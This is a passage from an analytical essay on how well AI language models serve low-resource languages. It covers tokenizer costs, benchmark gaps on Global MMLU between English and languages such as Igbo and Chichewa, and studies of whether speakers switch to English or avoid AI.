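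Applying this to the worked example above roughly illustrates why languages with a lot of text and languages with little fare differently. For English with its full corpus, the 16% adds 0.012 to the loss and the 5% takes off less than 0.002, so English gets worse. For the language with a thousandth of the text, the 5% takes off 0.028, so it gains overall. Longpre and colleagues estimate that quadrupling the number of languages without harming any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% fewer per language.

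That calculation assumes that a developer gives every language the same share of the training. In practice, shares depend on a sampling rule, which matters a great deal for small languages. One common rule sets shares in proportion to each language's amount of text raised to a power below one. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used 0.3, as many earlier projects had. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another then appears about eight times as often (1,000^0.3). The smaller language gets a far larger share than it would in proportion to its text, but training also repeats each of its pages about 125 times as often as a page of the larger one.

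Longpre and colleagues trained their multilingual models using a rule called UniMax, which gives languages equal shares of the training if they have enough text. Icelandic got 1.42%, the same as French, but Papiamentu had too little text for an equal share and got 0.066%.

Dag and colleagues studied a newer design, the mixture-of-experts model, which stores many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Such a model can hold far more parameters without doing much more computation. They trained 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages, keeping the amount of training text per language the same across the comparisons. Going from 12 languages to 200 made an ordinary model worse in the original 12, but this decline was 83% smaller with 32 experts.

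However, when Dag and colleagues restored the average quality of the original languages after an expansion, the model was still worse than before in many of them. Their 200 languages were also among those with the most text in FineWeb2, so the experiment has little bearing on the more than 1,600 other combinations of language and script in that corpus.

### How tokenizers cut up small languages

A tokenizer's vocabulary is also limited in size. Most developers build it with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text and joins them into a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, such as the 64,000 pieces in Longpre and colleagues' models. Common words end up as single pieces, while rare words stay split into several.

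Whether a word counts as common depends on the whole sample. In most languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. Suppose a small language makes up a thousandth as much of the sample as English. Its most common word is then about as frequent as the 1,000th English word, and its 64th about as frequent as the 64,000th. If the sample contained only those two languages and the 64,000 places in the vocabulary were filled by frequency alone, only a few dozen would go to the small language's words. Real vocabularies are less extreme, since languages share pieces and developers often rebalance the sample.

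A language's script can make the problem worse. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, three. "The water is cold" takes 17 bytes, and its Hindi translation, "पानी ठंडा है", takes 32. A tokenizer usually turns the English sentence into four tokens, one for each word. If it had learned no Hindi pieces, it would turn the Hindi sentence into 32 tokens, one for each byte. With a good Hindi vocabulary, it would need about three.

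The number of tokens a sentence needs depends heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for the same short greeting in 20 languages. GPT-4 Turbo, the previous model, needed 27 tokens for the English and 90 for the Hindi. GPT-4o's new tokenizer reduced the English to 24 and the Hindi to 31, the change that *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* singles out. The Hindi greeting went from 3.3 times as many tokens as the English to 1.3 times as many.

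Developers who use these models through OpenAI's programming interface pay by the token, so with the old tokenizer a Hindi conversation cost more than three times as much as an English one with the same content. It was also slower, because the model produces its answer one token at a time. *BYOL* lists both problems among the practical disadvantages for speakers of underrepresented languages. The extra tokens also take up more of the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can take in at once. With the old tokenizer, a window of 100,000 tokens would hold only as much Hindi as fits into 30,000 tokens of English. With the new one, the equivalent is about 77,000.

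In their survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) explain that a tokenizer often cuts words at arbitrary points, so the same ending is split differently in different words and the model has trouble recognizing it. This is worst in languages such as Greenlandic that pack a lot of grammar into each word. Because the pieces carry less meaning, a million tokens of the language also give the model fewer sentences to learn from than a million tokens of English. Optional accents further reduce the number of examples the model sees of each written form, as do competing spellings in Lombard.

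Models that read bytes directly avoid the arbitrary cuts a tokenizer makes in words, but they still have to process longer sequences for scripts that need more bytes per character.

### What comes after pretraining

After pretraining, a model simply continues text, so it may well answer a question in Faroese with more questions. To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. People then compare several of its answers, and developers use these comparisons to train it to give the kind people prefer. Both steps need native speakers, whom developers have to find and usually pay, and a corpus of web pages can't replace them.

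Most low-resource languages lack enough instruction data, according to *BYOL*, so the project machine-translated requests and answers from larger languages into Chichewa and Māori, the two languages it added. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most of GPT-4's pretraining data and alignment data, which includes ratings of answers, was in English. A model can carry habits it learned from English ratings, such as giving a direct answer first, into another language, but only speakers of that language can judge whether those habits suit it.

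*BYOL* estimates that thousands of languages also have no standard test. To compare translation systems in such languages, it has each system translate an English sentence into the language and back, and a program checks how close the result is to the original. This needs no native speaker, but a system that returned the English sentence unchanged at both stages would get a perfect score. Even Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, had no large, easy test that suited Jeha and colleagues' small models, so they translated an English one.

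These shortages are separate from the shortage of web text, but languages with little text also tend to have few paid annotators. They also matter for feedback, because a developer with no test in a language won't notice when a new model gets worse in it.

### How closely quality follows the amount of text

Models tend to perform better in languages with more text. Li and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Bush and colleagues, found a strong correlation between a model's results in a language and the language's share of the pretraining corpus. Wein (2025) reports in *Can Uniform Meaning Representation Help GPT-4 Translate from Indigenous Languages?* that Robinson and colleagues (2023) found the number of Wikipedia entries in a language to be the best predictor of ChatGPT's translation quality.

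For some languages, a model may have almost no text to learn from. Wein asked GPT-4 to translate a sentence from Kukama, an Indigenous language of the Amazon. The reference translation is "He run in the forest", but GPT-4 produced "He plays with his younger brother at the river." The English is fluent, so a reader who doesn't know Kukama can't tell that it is wrong.

The most detailed figures come from *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, a study by researchers at Columbia University. They put 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion and ethics, to two OpenAI models in 21 languages. They asked the models to answer as a citizen of a country where people speak the language, and counted an answer as an error if it was off by at least half of the survey's average. The logarithm of each language's share of the world's websites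 accounted for 72% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. The corresponding correlations have strengths of about 0.85 and 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These figures are weaker evidence for step 1 than they look. The test measures knowledge of a society's opinions, which is only part of what people want from a chatbot. With 21 languages, a few unusual ones can shift the result. Hindi and Swahili both stood out, and the researchers suggest that this is because so much text about India and Kenya is in English. Error rates also depend partly on where a country's answers fall on the scale. If the survey average is 2 out of 10, an answer of 3 counts as an error, but if the average is 8, an answer of 5 doesn't. Languages with few websites also tend to be spoken in poorer countries, and some in countries with censorship, where people may not publish what they would tell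 an interviewer.

The drop from 72% to 44% is more informative. The web can't have changed much between the two models, so OpenAI must have changed something else, and the researchers point to new data and methods. The gap in error rates between low-resource and high-resource languages was 10 percentage points narrower for GPT-4o than for its predecessor, but partly because GPT-4o made more errors in the high-resource languages, especially English.

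Other researchers have asked whether some languages are inherently harder for models to learn. Two studies from 2018, covering 21 and 50 languages, found that models did worse in languages with many word endings. Shani and colleagues review the later work and conclude that most of this difference came from the tools researchers used. The gap between languages with simple and complex words became much smaller once researchers split words at sensible places and gave each language a comparable amount of text. They argue that gaps between languages generally tend to shrink when segmentation, encoding and exposure to data are equal.

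This conclusion is evidence against the idea that small languages are doomed to weak models, but it only partly undermines step 1. The Hindi example shows that fixing the tokenizer helps even without new text, so developers are responsible for at least some of the gap. However, a lack of "exposure to data" is largely the same thing as a shortage of text. If a gap closes when two languages have the same amount of text, then the difference in text was part of the cause.

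A developer also could not equalise exposure for a real small language such as Faroese. Cutting the English text to the amount available in Faroese would remove almost all of it, and the model would then have less knowledge to draw on in Faroese too, because much of that knowledge comes from other languages.

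## How far behind are models in small languages in 2026, and is the gap closing?

In 2026 the leading models answer exam questions nearly as well in Nepali or Swahili as in English. They score several points lower in languages such as Igbo and Yoruba, but the gap is shrinking. But exam questions mostly measure how well a model understands a language. Results on grammar are much patchier, and most of the world's languages have no results.

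### One test, five models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, gives results by language on Global MMLU. This test extends MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice exam questions, to 42 languages. The table shows how many percentage points each model scored below its own English result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 belongs to a smaller, cheaper class of model than the two Opus models.

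| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English score | 91.8% | 93.4% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| 15 high-resource languages | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 12.6 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Igbo | 19.9 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Yoruba | 14.9 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
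| Chichewa | 19.8 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Somali | 16.3 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Malagasy | 13.4 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Shona | 16.1 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Hausa | 12.8 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Kyrgyz | 10.4 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Swahili | 8.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Amharic | 8.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Sinhala | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Nepali | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

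English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank. On Global MMLU, the larger models still lose less than two points on average in high-resource languages such as Polish and Korean, so beyond a certain amount of text, more of it makes little difference on this test. The World Bank's August 2026 analysis infers from counts of web addresses that models often lack accuracy in the languages of poorer countries, but it doesn't measure any model. The Global MMLU results support that inference for Igbo and Yoruba, but much less for Hindi, Bengali and Vietnamese, which are in the mid-resource group.

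Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are successive versions from the same developer, so comparing them shows the trend most clearly. All 12 low-resource languages improved between them, by 1.2 points on average. Somali gained the most (2.6 points) and Swahili the least (0.6). High-resource languages gained 0.1 points and mid-resource ones 0.3. English fell by half a point, which accounts for almost a third of the narrowing of the gap with English. Half a point in a single language may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain gains in all 12 low-resource languages.

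The remaining gap looks larger when measured by errors. Opus 4.8 got 7.1% of the English questions wrong and 17.1% of the Igbo ones, or 2.4 times as many. Across the 12 low-resource languages, it made 1.8 times as many errors as in English, compared with 2.1 times for Opus 4.7.

The size of the model matters much more in these languages than in English. Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.1 points below Opus 4.8 in English, but 8.2 points below it in the low-resource languages and 13.6 points below in Chichewa. This fits Jeha and colleagues' finding that bigger models gain more from English text when they have little text in another language. A Chichewa speaker therefore loses far more than an English speaker by using the cheaper model.

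The choice of developer also matters more in small languages. In English, the three companies' best models score within 1.4 points of one another. In Igbo, Opus 4.8 scored 82.9%, GPT-5.4 86.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89.3%. All three companies can crawl the same public web, so a shortage of Igbo text there can't fully explain Opus 4.8's lower score. Google may have Igbo text that the others lack, or it may make better use of what everyone has. But in Kyrgyz, Gemini did worse than both rivals.

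### Earlier and later models

The gap was much wider a few years ago. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and did significantly better in other languages. OpenAI also worked with outside researchers to write tests in five African languages. The table shows how two of OpenAI's cheaper models scored on one of these tests, which has about 500 questions per language.

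| | English | Amharic | Hausa | Northern Sotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 6.1 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9 | 42.7 | 58.5 | 37.4 |
| Change in the gap to English | | −23.0 | −18.8 | +3.1 |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o had narrowed the gap between these languages and English. Its figures for the cheaper models also show this for Amharic and Hausa. In Northern Sotho, GPT-4o mini did better than its predecessor, but it improved more in English, so the gap grew. Amharic's very low starting point may partly reflect its script, which, like Devanagari, takes three bytes per character. By 2026 Amharic was among the higher-scoring low-resource languages on Global MMLU, although that is a different test.

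*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2025) still described a large gap in both ability and safety between a handful of dominant languages and the rest. Global MMLU can't show whether the safety gap has since narrowed, because it doesn't test whether a model refuses a dangerous request as reliably in Somali as in English.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives only the average over all 42 languages:

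| Class of model | Earlier versions | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 86.1% (Sonnet 4.6) | 89.0% (Sonnet 5) |
| Opus | 89.9% (Opus 4.7), 90.4% (Opus 4.8) | 92.5% (Opus 5) |
| Fable | 93.6% (Fable 5) | 94.0% (Fable 5.1) |

With an average of 94.0%, the gap is unlikely to be large. Suppose none of the 30 better-resourced languages, including English, scored above 95%, a ceiling higher than any English score in May. The 12 low-resource languages would then average at least 91.5%, and their gap to English would be at most 3.5 points, compared with 5.6 points for Opus 4.8.

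Some of the improvement may come from how Anthropic ran the test. In September, it set its models to their maximum effort, which lets them reason longer before answering. The May card mentions only that Opus 4.8 could reason before answering.

### Reasoning in English

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, often in English whatever the language of the question. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning in English helps. They gave six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models 250 maths problems in languages including Swahili, Telugu and Bengali, and 198 expert-level science questions in Danish and five Indian languages. To make a model reason in the question's language, they instructed it to do so and began its reasoning with a few words in that language.

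Models generally gave more correct answers when they reasoned in English. The advantage was larger for less well-resourced languages, and much larger on science questions than on maths problems. Danish was an exception, with a fairly small difference even in science. One of the models, QwQ-32B, checked its work and broke problems into steps more often when it reasoned in English.

But to reason in English, the model must first understand the question. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to check QwQ-32B's wrong answers for translation mistakes that reasoning in the original language would have avoided. In the maths problems, such mistakes caused 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. In the science questions, the shares were 44% and 33% respectively. The gap is probably smaller in science because the questions are hard enough for the model to get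 many of them wrong even when it has understood them.

These shares of the wrong answers suggest that understanding the question is the main weakness in a low-resource language when the task itself is easy, though they don't show how often the model failed. A model can learn mathematics from English text, but it needs some Swahili text to learn what a Swahili sentence means.

The results date from October 2025 and cover only open-weight models working on maths and science. Saji and colleagues leave open whether the leading commercial models behave the same way. If they do, a Yoruba speaker needs to read English to check how the model reached its answer.

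### Grammar, writing and speech

Anthropic's tests are multiple-choice, like the Welsh exam questions given to GPT-4, so the models didn't have to write any Igbo or Yoruba. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests may miss fluency, grammar and cultural awareness.

The M-GATE benchmark, described in tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?*, tests 70 models in 30 languages, including Basque, Kinyarwanda and Fijian. One part tests grammar by asking a model whether a sentence is correct, so guessing would score about 50%. In Fijian, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest on this part, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored below 50% and Meta's Muse Spark only 23%.

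A model with no knowledge of Fijian should score near 50%. Unless the Fijian part is very short, a score of 23% means that Muse Spark was systematically wrong, accepting bad sentences and rejecting good ones. It may be applying the rules of another language, or the answer key may contain errors. Fijian speakers would have to read the sentences to find out.

GPT-5.5 was also the best model in M-GATE at round-trip translation, in which a model translates a text into another language and back. *BYOL* uses this test too. tcworld reports the result for the 30 languages combined, so GPT-5.5 may not be the best in Fijian. A model can also do well on the test when its translation is ungrammatical, because it can recover the meaning from its own clumsy sentence.

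Judging a sentence is also easier than writing one. None of these tests had native speakers read a page of a model's prose and mark what sounded wrong. That would better reflect what people experience when they ask a chatbot for a letter in Basque.

The tests don't cover speech either. Anthropic's models produce only text. GPT-4o could listen and speak, but OpenAI tested it in the five African languages using text. A model's understanding of speech depends on recordings as well as written text, so its exam scores are a poor guide to how it would handle a voice message. This matters most for languages that people speak daily but seldom write.

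### What the tests leave out

Most multilingual tests consist of translated English questions. MMLU includes questions about American history and law, so a model can do well on a Yoruba translation without knowing anything about Nigerian land law, which a Yoruba speaker might need to ask about. INCLUDE avoids this by taking questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages. Opus 4.8 scored 87.6% on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.7%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, still has this test. The September card omits it but keeps a test of culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, on which Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0%.

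Translation can also distort scores. If a translator makes a question unclear, a good model may get it wrong, and the gap to English looks larger than it is. Machine translation can make the gap look smaller, because its sentences often follow English wording closely, which makes them easier for a model trained mostly on English than the sentences a native speaker would write. Saji and colleagues used machine translation to add Hindi, Malayalam and Danish to their maths problems and checked the results by hand. Jeha and colleagues' Arabic test was also machine-translated.

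High English scores limit what Global MMLU can show about whether the gap is closing. All five models in the May comparison scored between 91.8% and 94.3% in English, and 100% isn't a realistic target because some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong. When English scores can hardly rise, other languages catch up on the test even if the gap is as wide as ever on harder work. Saji and colleagues found this kind of difference between school maths and expert science.

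The hardest current tests are seldom available in many languages. Anthropic ran dozens of tests on Fable 5.1 and the closely related Mythos 5.1, including long software projects and office work across many applications, but reported results by human language for only two, both multiple-choice. Those results don't show whether Fable 5.1 would handle a week of accounting as well with instructions in Hausa as with instructions in English.

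The choice of languages in these tests probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The smallest language in Global MMLU is Lithuanian, with about three million speakers, and the test has no Welsh, Basque, Faroese or Papiamentu. M-GATE covers Basque and Fijian, and *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) presents an automatically updated leaderboard that covers translation, maths, general knowledge and reasoning in up to 200 languages. But 200 is less than 3% of the world's languages, and the languages with tests tend to be those with enough text and trained people to create the tests. GPT-4's mistranslation from Kukama may be closer to what speakers of the other 97% experience, although newer models may do better.

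### What a smaller gap means for the loop

The link between scarce text and poor comprehension (step 1) has weakened, at least in the low-resource languages that developers test. Public text in Somali can't have grown much between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the Somali score rose by 2.6 points. Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public web pages, other datasets and synthetic data written by other models, so it may have added Somali text from elsewhere. If the gain came mainly from better transfer from other languages, comprehension of Somali depends more on overall progress in AI than on how much Somali speakers publish. A fall in their writing would then do little harm to the next model's comprehension.

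The same argument is weaker for writing, since added English helped less with writing in Jeha and colleagues' experiments. A model also can't learn Fijian grammar from English. It needs Fijian text, so step 1 may still operate for writing even after the exam scores have converged.

A weak model might put speakers off using AI at all, or lead them to write to it in English instead of their own language. The first effect depends on how good the model is in their language, which has improved almost everywhere on the published tests. The second depends on how much better it is in English. GPT-4o mini was better at Northern Sotho than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Northern Sotho fell further behind English.

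The gap also depends on which model people can afford. Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly 20 points lower in Chichewa than in English, but Opus 4.8 only about seven points lower. Cheaper models are improving quickly, and Sonnet 5's average over the 42 languages is within a point of Opus 4.7's. If this continues, users of cheaper models will get roughly the understanding that the best models had a short time earlier. They too will then have less reason to use English, unless English has by then pulled further ahead on the best models and the hardest tasks.

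## Do speakers switch language, or avoid AI, when it serves their language badly?

There is good evidence that speakers switch language, but only weak evidence that poor model quality makes them do it. Many speakers of smaller languages write to AI in English, and people use AI less in countries whose main language has little text online. Both patterns fit step 2 of the loop, in which speakers turn away from a weak model, but they also fit other explanations, such as schooling in English. The studies that found these patterns did not vary a model's quality while keeping everything else the same.

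### Avoiding AI

The main evidence that people stay away from AI altogether comes from Microsoft. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares 147 economies using the company's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries whose dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% in the others.

Low-resource countries also tend to be poorer, so Misra and colleagues adjusted for income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population. This shrank the gap in AI use from 11.4 points to 2.1, so language could explain less than a fifth of the original gap. But 2.1 points is about a fifth (95% interval 4% to 38%) of the roughly 10% of people who use AI in these countries.

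They estimated the gap in four ways. Regression predicts AI use from income and the other factors. Weighting counts a country more heavily if it resembles the low-resource countries. The other two methods combine regression and weighting.

| Method | Gap in AI use (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression (main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
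| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |
| Weighting with a regression correction | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |

Two of the intervals just include zero, so by those methods there may be no gap. The four estimates are similar, but they use the same countries, so they are not independent evidence. After weighting, the comparison group carries only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries, which partly explains why the intervals are so wide.

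Misra and colleagues give each country a single label based on its dominant language, which GPT-5 identified from the CIA's *World Factbook*. They checked that language against their lists of high- and mid-resource languages, and a country whose language was on neither list counted as low-resource. Kenya and Nigeria count as high-resource, presumably because of English, although most people there speak Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or another African language at home. Indonesia counts as low-resource, even though the paper lists Indonesian as mid-resource. Angola counts as high-resource and Mozambique as low-resource, although Portuguese is the official language of both.

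Misra and colleagues found similar or larger gaps with other labelling rules. Random labelling mistakes would usually make a real gap look smaller, but these mistakes don't look random. Many of the African countries in the high-resource group have English, French or Portuguese as an official language, so the label partly reflects whether a country has a large language to fall back on. The controls also leave out schooling, literacy and knowledge of English, which could all affect how many people use AI.

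The results have little bearing on minority languages. Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom and Kazakhstan count as high-resource, so the comparison can't show whether speakers of Irish, Basque, Welsh or Kazakh avoid AI. It also can't detect switching, because a Yoruba speaker who writes to a chatbot in English still counts as an AI user.

Models improved in many low-resource languages between 2024 and 2025, so if poor quality was keeping people away, the gap in AI use between low-resource countries and others should have narrowed. Over that year the share of people using AI rose from 8.5% to 9.9% in the low-resource countries and from 17.2% to 21.3% in the others. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the gap after controls. They estimated a change of 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. That interval is wider than the gap itself, so the gap could have shrunk or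 grown a lot without the study detecting it. People may also need more than a year to notice that a tool has improved.

### Writing to AI in English

Records of conversations show which language people use. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. The study sampled up to 250 people per country, for a total of 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories.

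In Africa, Asia and Oceania, the share of users who wrote mostly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know English, while in Europe and the Americas it was generally smaller. This comparison probably exaggerates the switch to English in poorer countries, because early chatbot users there are likely to be better educated than average and to know more English.

Daepp and Slaughter then compared how often people used each language with the average score of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam. The five African languages with scores averaged 41.3, the 12 from Asia and Oceania 58.1, and the 12 from Europe and the Americas 64.6. Languages scoring below about 65 were generally used less than a hundredth as often as English, and above that level use tended to rise with the score. If 65 is a threshold, improvements have little effect on language choice until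 a model reaches it, and then have a large effect. Models have improved so much since 2024 that many more languages have probably passed it, so their use should be clearly higher in newer logs.

But the sampling could produce part of this pattern. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, each of which could contribute 250 users, while Amharic is spoken mainly in one. Arabic is harder to explain this way, because it is also spoken in about 20 countries and its count was still below a hundredth of English's. However, the program that identified the languages labels several varieties of Arabic separately, which may have split the count. Daepp and Slaughter say their descriptive study can't show what causes the differences. They also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, so people who tried the chatbot in Hausa, got a bad answer and never came back are missing.

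*RealityTest* (2026), a British government study of how people find out whether they are talking to a machine, also asked participants which language they use with AI. It recruited them in April 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The table covers the 784 people who remained after quality checks, grouped by the language in which they took part.

| Language of the study | Participants | Named it as their primary language | Use AI in it |
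|---|---|---|---|
| English | 197 | 76% | 96% |
| Spanish | 152 | 85% | 64% |
| French | 142 | 64% | 50% |
| Mandarin | 142 | 49% | 30% |
| Hindi | 151 | 86% | 13% |

The Mandarin figure is low partly because many of the participants lived in Canada, Britain or the United States. But 84% of the Hindi group lived in India, and nearly all of them used AI in another language, mostly English.

Model quality is unlikely to explain why 64% of the Spanish group but only 13% of the Hindi group use AI in their language. In Anthropic's results from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only a few tenths of a point lower in mid-resource languages, the group that includes Hindi, than in high-resource ones. Hindi speakers may be judging by older models, which were worse and needed far more tokens for Hindi, or by the quality of the writing, which exam questions don't test. It seems more likely that the Indians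 who sign up to Prolific already use English at university and in the office. Using English didn't keep them from using AI, since 91% of the Hindi group used AI daily, the highest share of the five groups.

Older logs also show a lot of English, but they are harder to interpret. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from a public collection of a million, most of them from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. English made up 76.3% of the sample, although it is the language of about 26% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian together account for about 14% of internet users but only three of the 600 conversations. The visitors were early adopters who had found an English-language website, so they were hardly typical of speakers of these languages.

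People in English-speaking countries don't always choose English either. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), 60.7% of conversations were in English and the rest were in 64 other languages, including Persian, Chinese, Russian and Yoruba. Some of these users may have been in Iran, China or Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, and connected through Australian servers.

### Language choice on Curaçao and Aruba

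In Bush and colleagues' Caribbean study, most of the 42 students named Papiamentu/o as their language for friends and family but English for AI, and English also dominated both of their conversations with the chatbot.

Bush and colleagues preregistered their main comparisons, publishing the plan before collecting data. Across all 42 students, the share of messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish rose from 14.9% in the conversation about studies to 23.6% in the one about food and customs, while Dutch and English fell from 78.1% to 67.4%. After correction for two comparisons, the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the topic made no difference) were 0.08 and 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

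Both differences were statistically significant among the 18 students who talked to GPT-5.5 (p = 0.043 each), but Bush and colleagues had not preregistered the separate analysis of each model. Neither difference was close to significant among the 24 students who used Llama 4 Maverick. The study therefore gives only tentative support to the idea that students bring in their local languages when the subject is local.

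A comparison group of 20 international students, at a medical school on Curaçao that teaches entirely in English, supports the idea more strongly. English made up 99.0% of their messages about studies but 87.1% of those about culture (p = 0.004). The languages that replaced it included Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish. All of the students talked to GPT-5.5, so a change of model can't explain the switch.

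Models' weakness in Papiamentu/o does not seem to fully explain why two-thirds of the students named English for AI. Dutch was their most common choice for university, at 59.5%, and models handle it well, so it would have served many of them as well as English. They may associate computers and the internet with English.

The timing of the switches is weak evidence about whether poor quality prompted them. Between 89% and 97% came after the chatbot asked a new question, and only a few came after a reply in the wrong language or a misunderstanding. But the researchers had told the chatbot to end every turn with a question, so nearly any switch would follow one.

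In an analysis of 35 students, those who rated themselves as more familiar with AI switched less often, with 1.26 fewer switches for each extra point on a five-point scale. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users may have learned that English gets better results, which would fit step 2, but settled habits would produce the same pattern.

The chatbot's English greeting makes all these results harder to interpret, because people tend to adopt the language of whoever they are talking to. Bush and colleagues say the greeting may have raised the share of English in both conversations, and they recommend varying it in future studies. Only 42 of the 64 students who started the first conversation completed the study, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

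### The reasons people give

Some people say they prefer English because the model understands it better. Prather, Leinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier*, asked programming students in Saudi Arabia, New Zealand and Portugal to describe a task in their own language so that a model could write the code, and then surveyed them. Several Arabic speakers said the model had trouble with their language, and some said English would have worked better. A Chinese speaker said it was easier to express thoughts in Chinese, "But more difficult for ChatGPT to understand me."

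The results support the complaints about Arabic. About 5% of the Arabic prompts produced correct code, compared with 15% of the Chinese prompts and 18% of the Portuguese ones. But the Arabic speakers were writing Java and the others Python, and the Chinese speakers were postgraduates, so the difference isn't only due to language.

The Arabic speakers wrote only 7 of their 1,152 prompts almost entirely in English, while the Chinese speakers wrote 26 of their 92 that way. If bad results drove people to English, the Arabic speakers should have switched most. The comparison is a weak test, because the researchers had asked everyone to use their own language and left out students who wrote only in English. Still, the Chinese speakers were the only group studying in English. One of them said that programming answers, documentation and videos are mostly in English, so writing prompts in Chinese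 felt like translating their own thoughts.

Many people use English with chatbots even when models handle their own language well, as they do Italian. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) surveyed chatbot users in Italy and found that 95% used Italian with chatbots and 52% also used English. Of the 529 people who explained their choice in writing, many used English for work and Italian for personal matters. Others chose the language they needed for the result (45 people) or the task (32), or wanted to practise their English (26). The reason closest to a complaint about quality, given by 27 people, was that more technical information is available in English. A similar rate of English use among Basque or Welsh speakers would therefore not by itself be evidence that models serve them badly.

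English doesn't always give better answers either. *CulturALL* (2026) tests models on everyday tasks that depend on local culture, in 14 languages. It reports that a model got 36.4% of the tasks right when the questions were translated into English, about 8 points less than with the original wording. Speakers who always switch to English for better answers may therefore get worse ones to local questions. But step 2 requires only that speakers believe English works better, and they can go on believing this after it stops being true.

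The worry about switching has reached public debate in Catalonia. Catalan News' *Digital content in Catalan booms on social media* summarises a report that lists "friction" among the threats from AI, meaning that people might give up Catalan if models answer more accurately in other languages. The report presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

### School, habit and the language of the screen

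Schoolwork was the main use of Bing Copilot for most users in two-thirds of the countries that Daepp and Slaughter studied, and its share was highest in the poorest countries. Many African countries teach in English, especially beyond primary school. A pupil in Nigeria with an assignment in English will paste in the question and ask for an answer in English, however good the model is at Igbo. Schoolwork could therefore account for much of the English in the African logs.

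Young people also use English online when AI is not involved. The Welsh Language Commissioner surveyed about 1,600 of them, and a large majority communicated mainly in English on social media, even with other Welsh speakers, according to the BBC's *Young people using English over Welsh on social media*. Wightwick (2025), in *Survey finds 'limited' use of Welsh language outside of schools*, reports that they use English because it is easier and reaches a wider audience. Only the first reason applies to chatbots. Someone who has texted friends in English for years will probably write to a chatbot in English too.

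The evidence from Iceland is more anecdotal. In remarks that China Daily reported in November 2025, the novelist Ragnar Jónasson said that Icelandic children read more in English, get their information from their phones and sometimes even speak English to one another. If he is right, these children may already be in the habit of using English before they use a chatbot, rather than picking it up from one.

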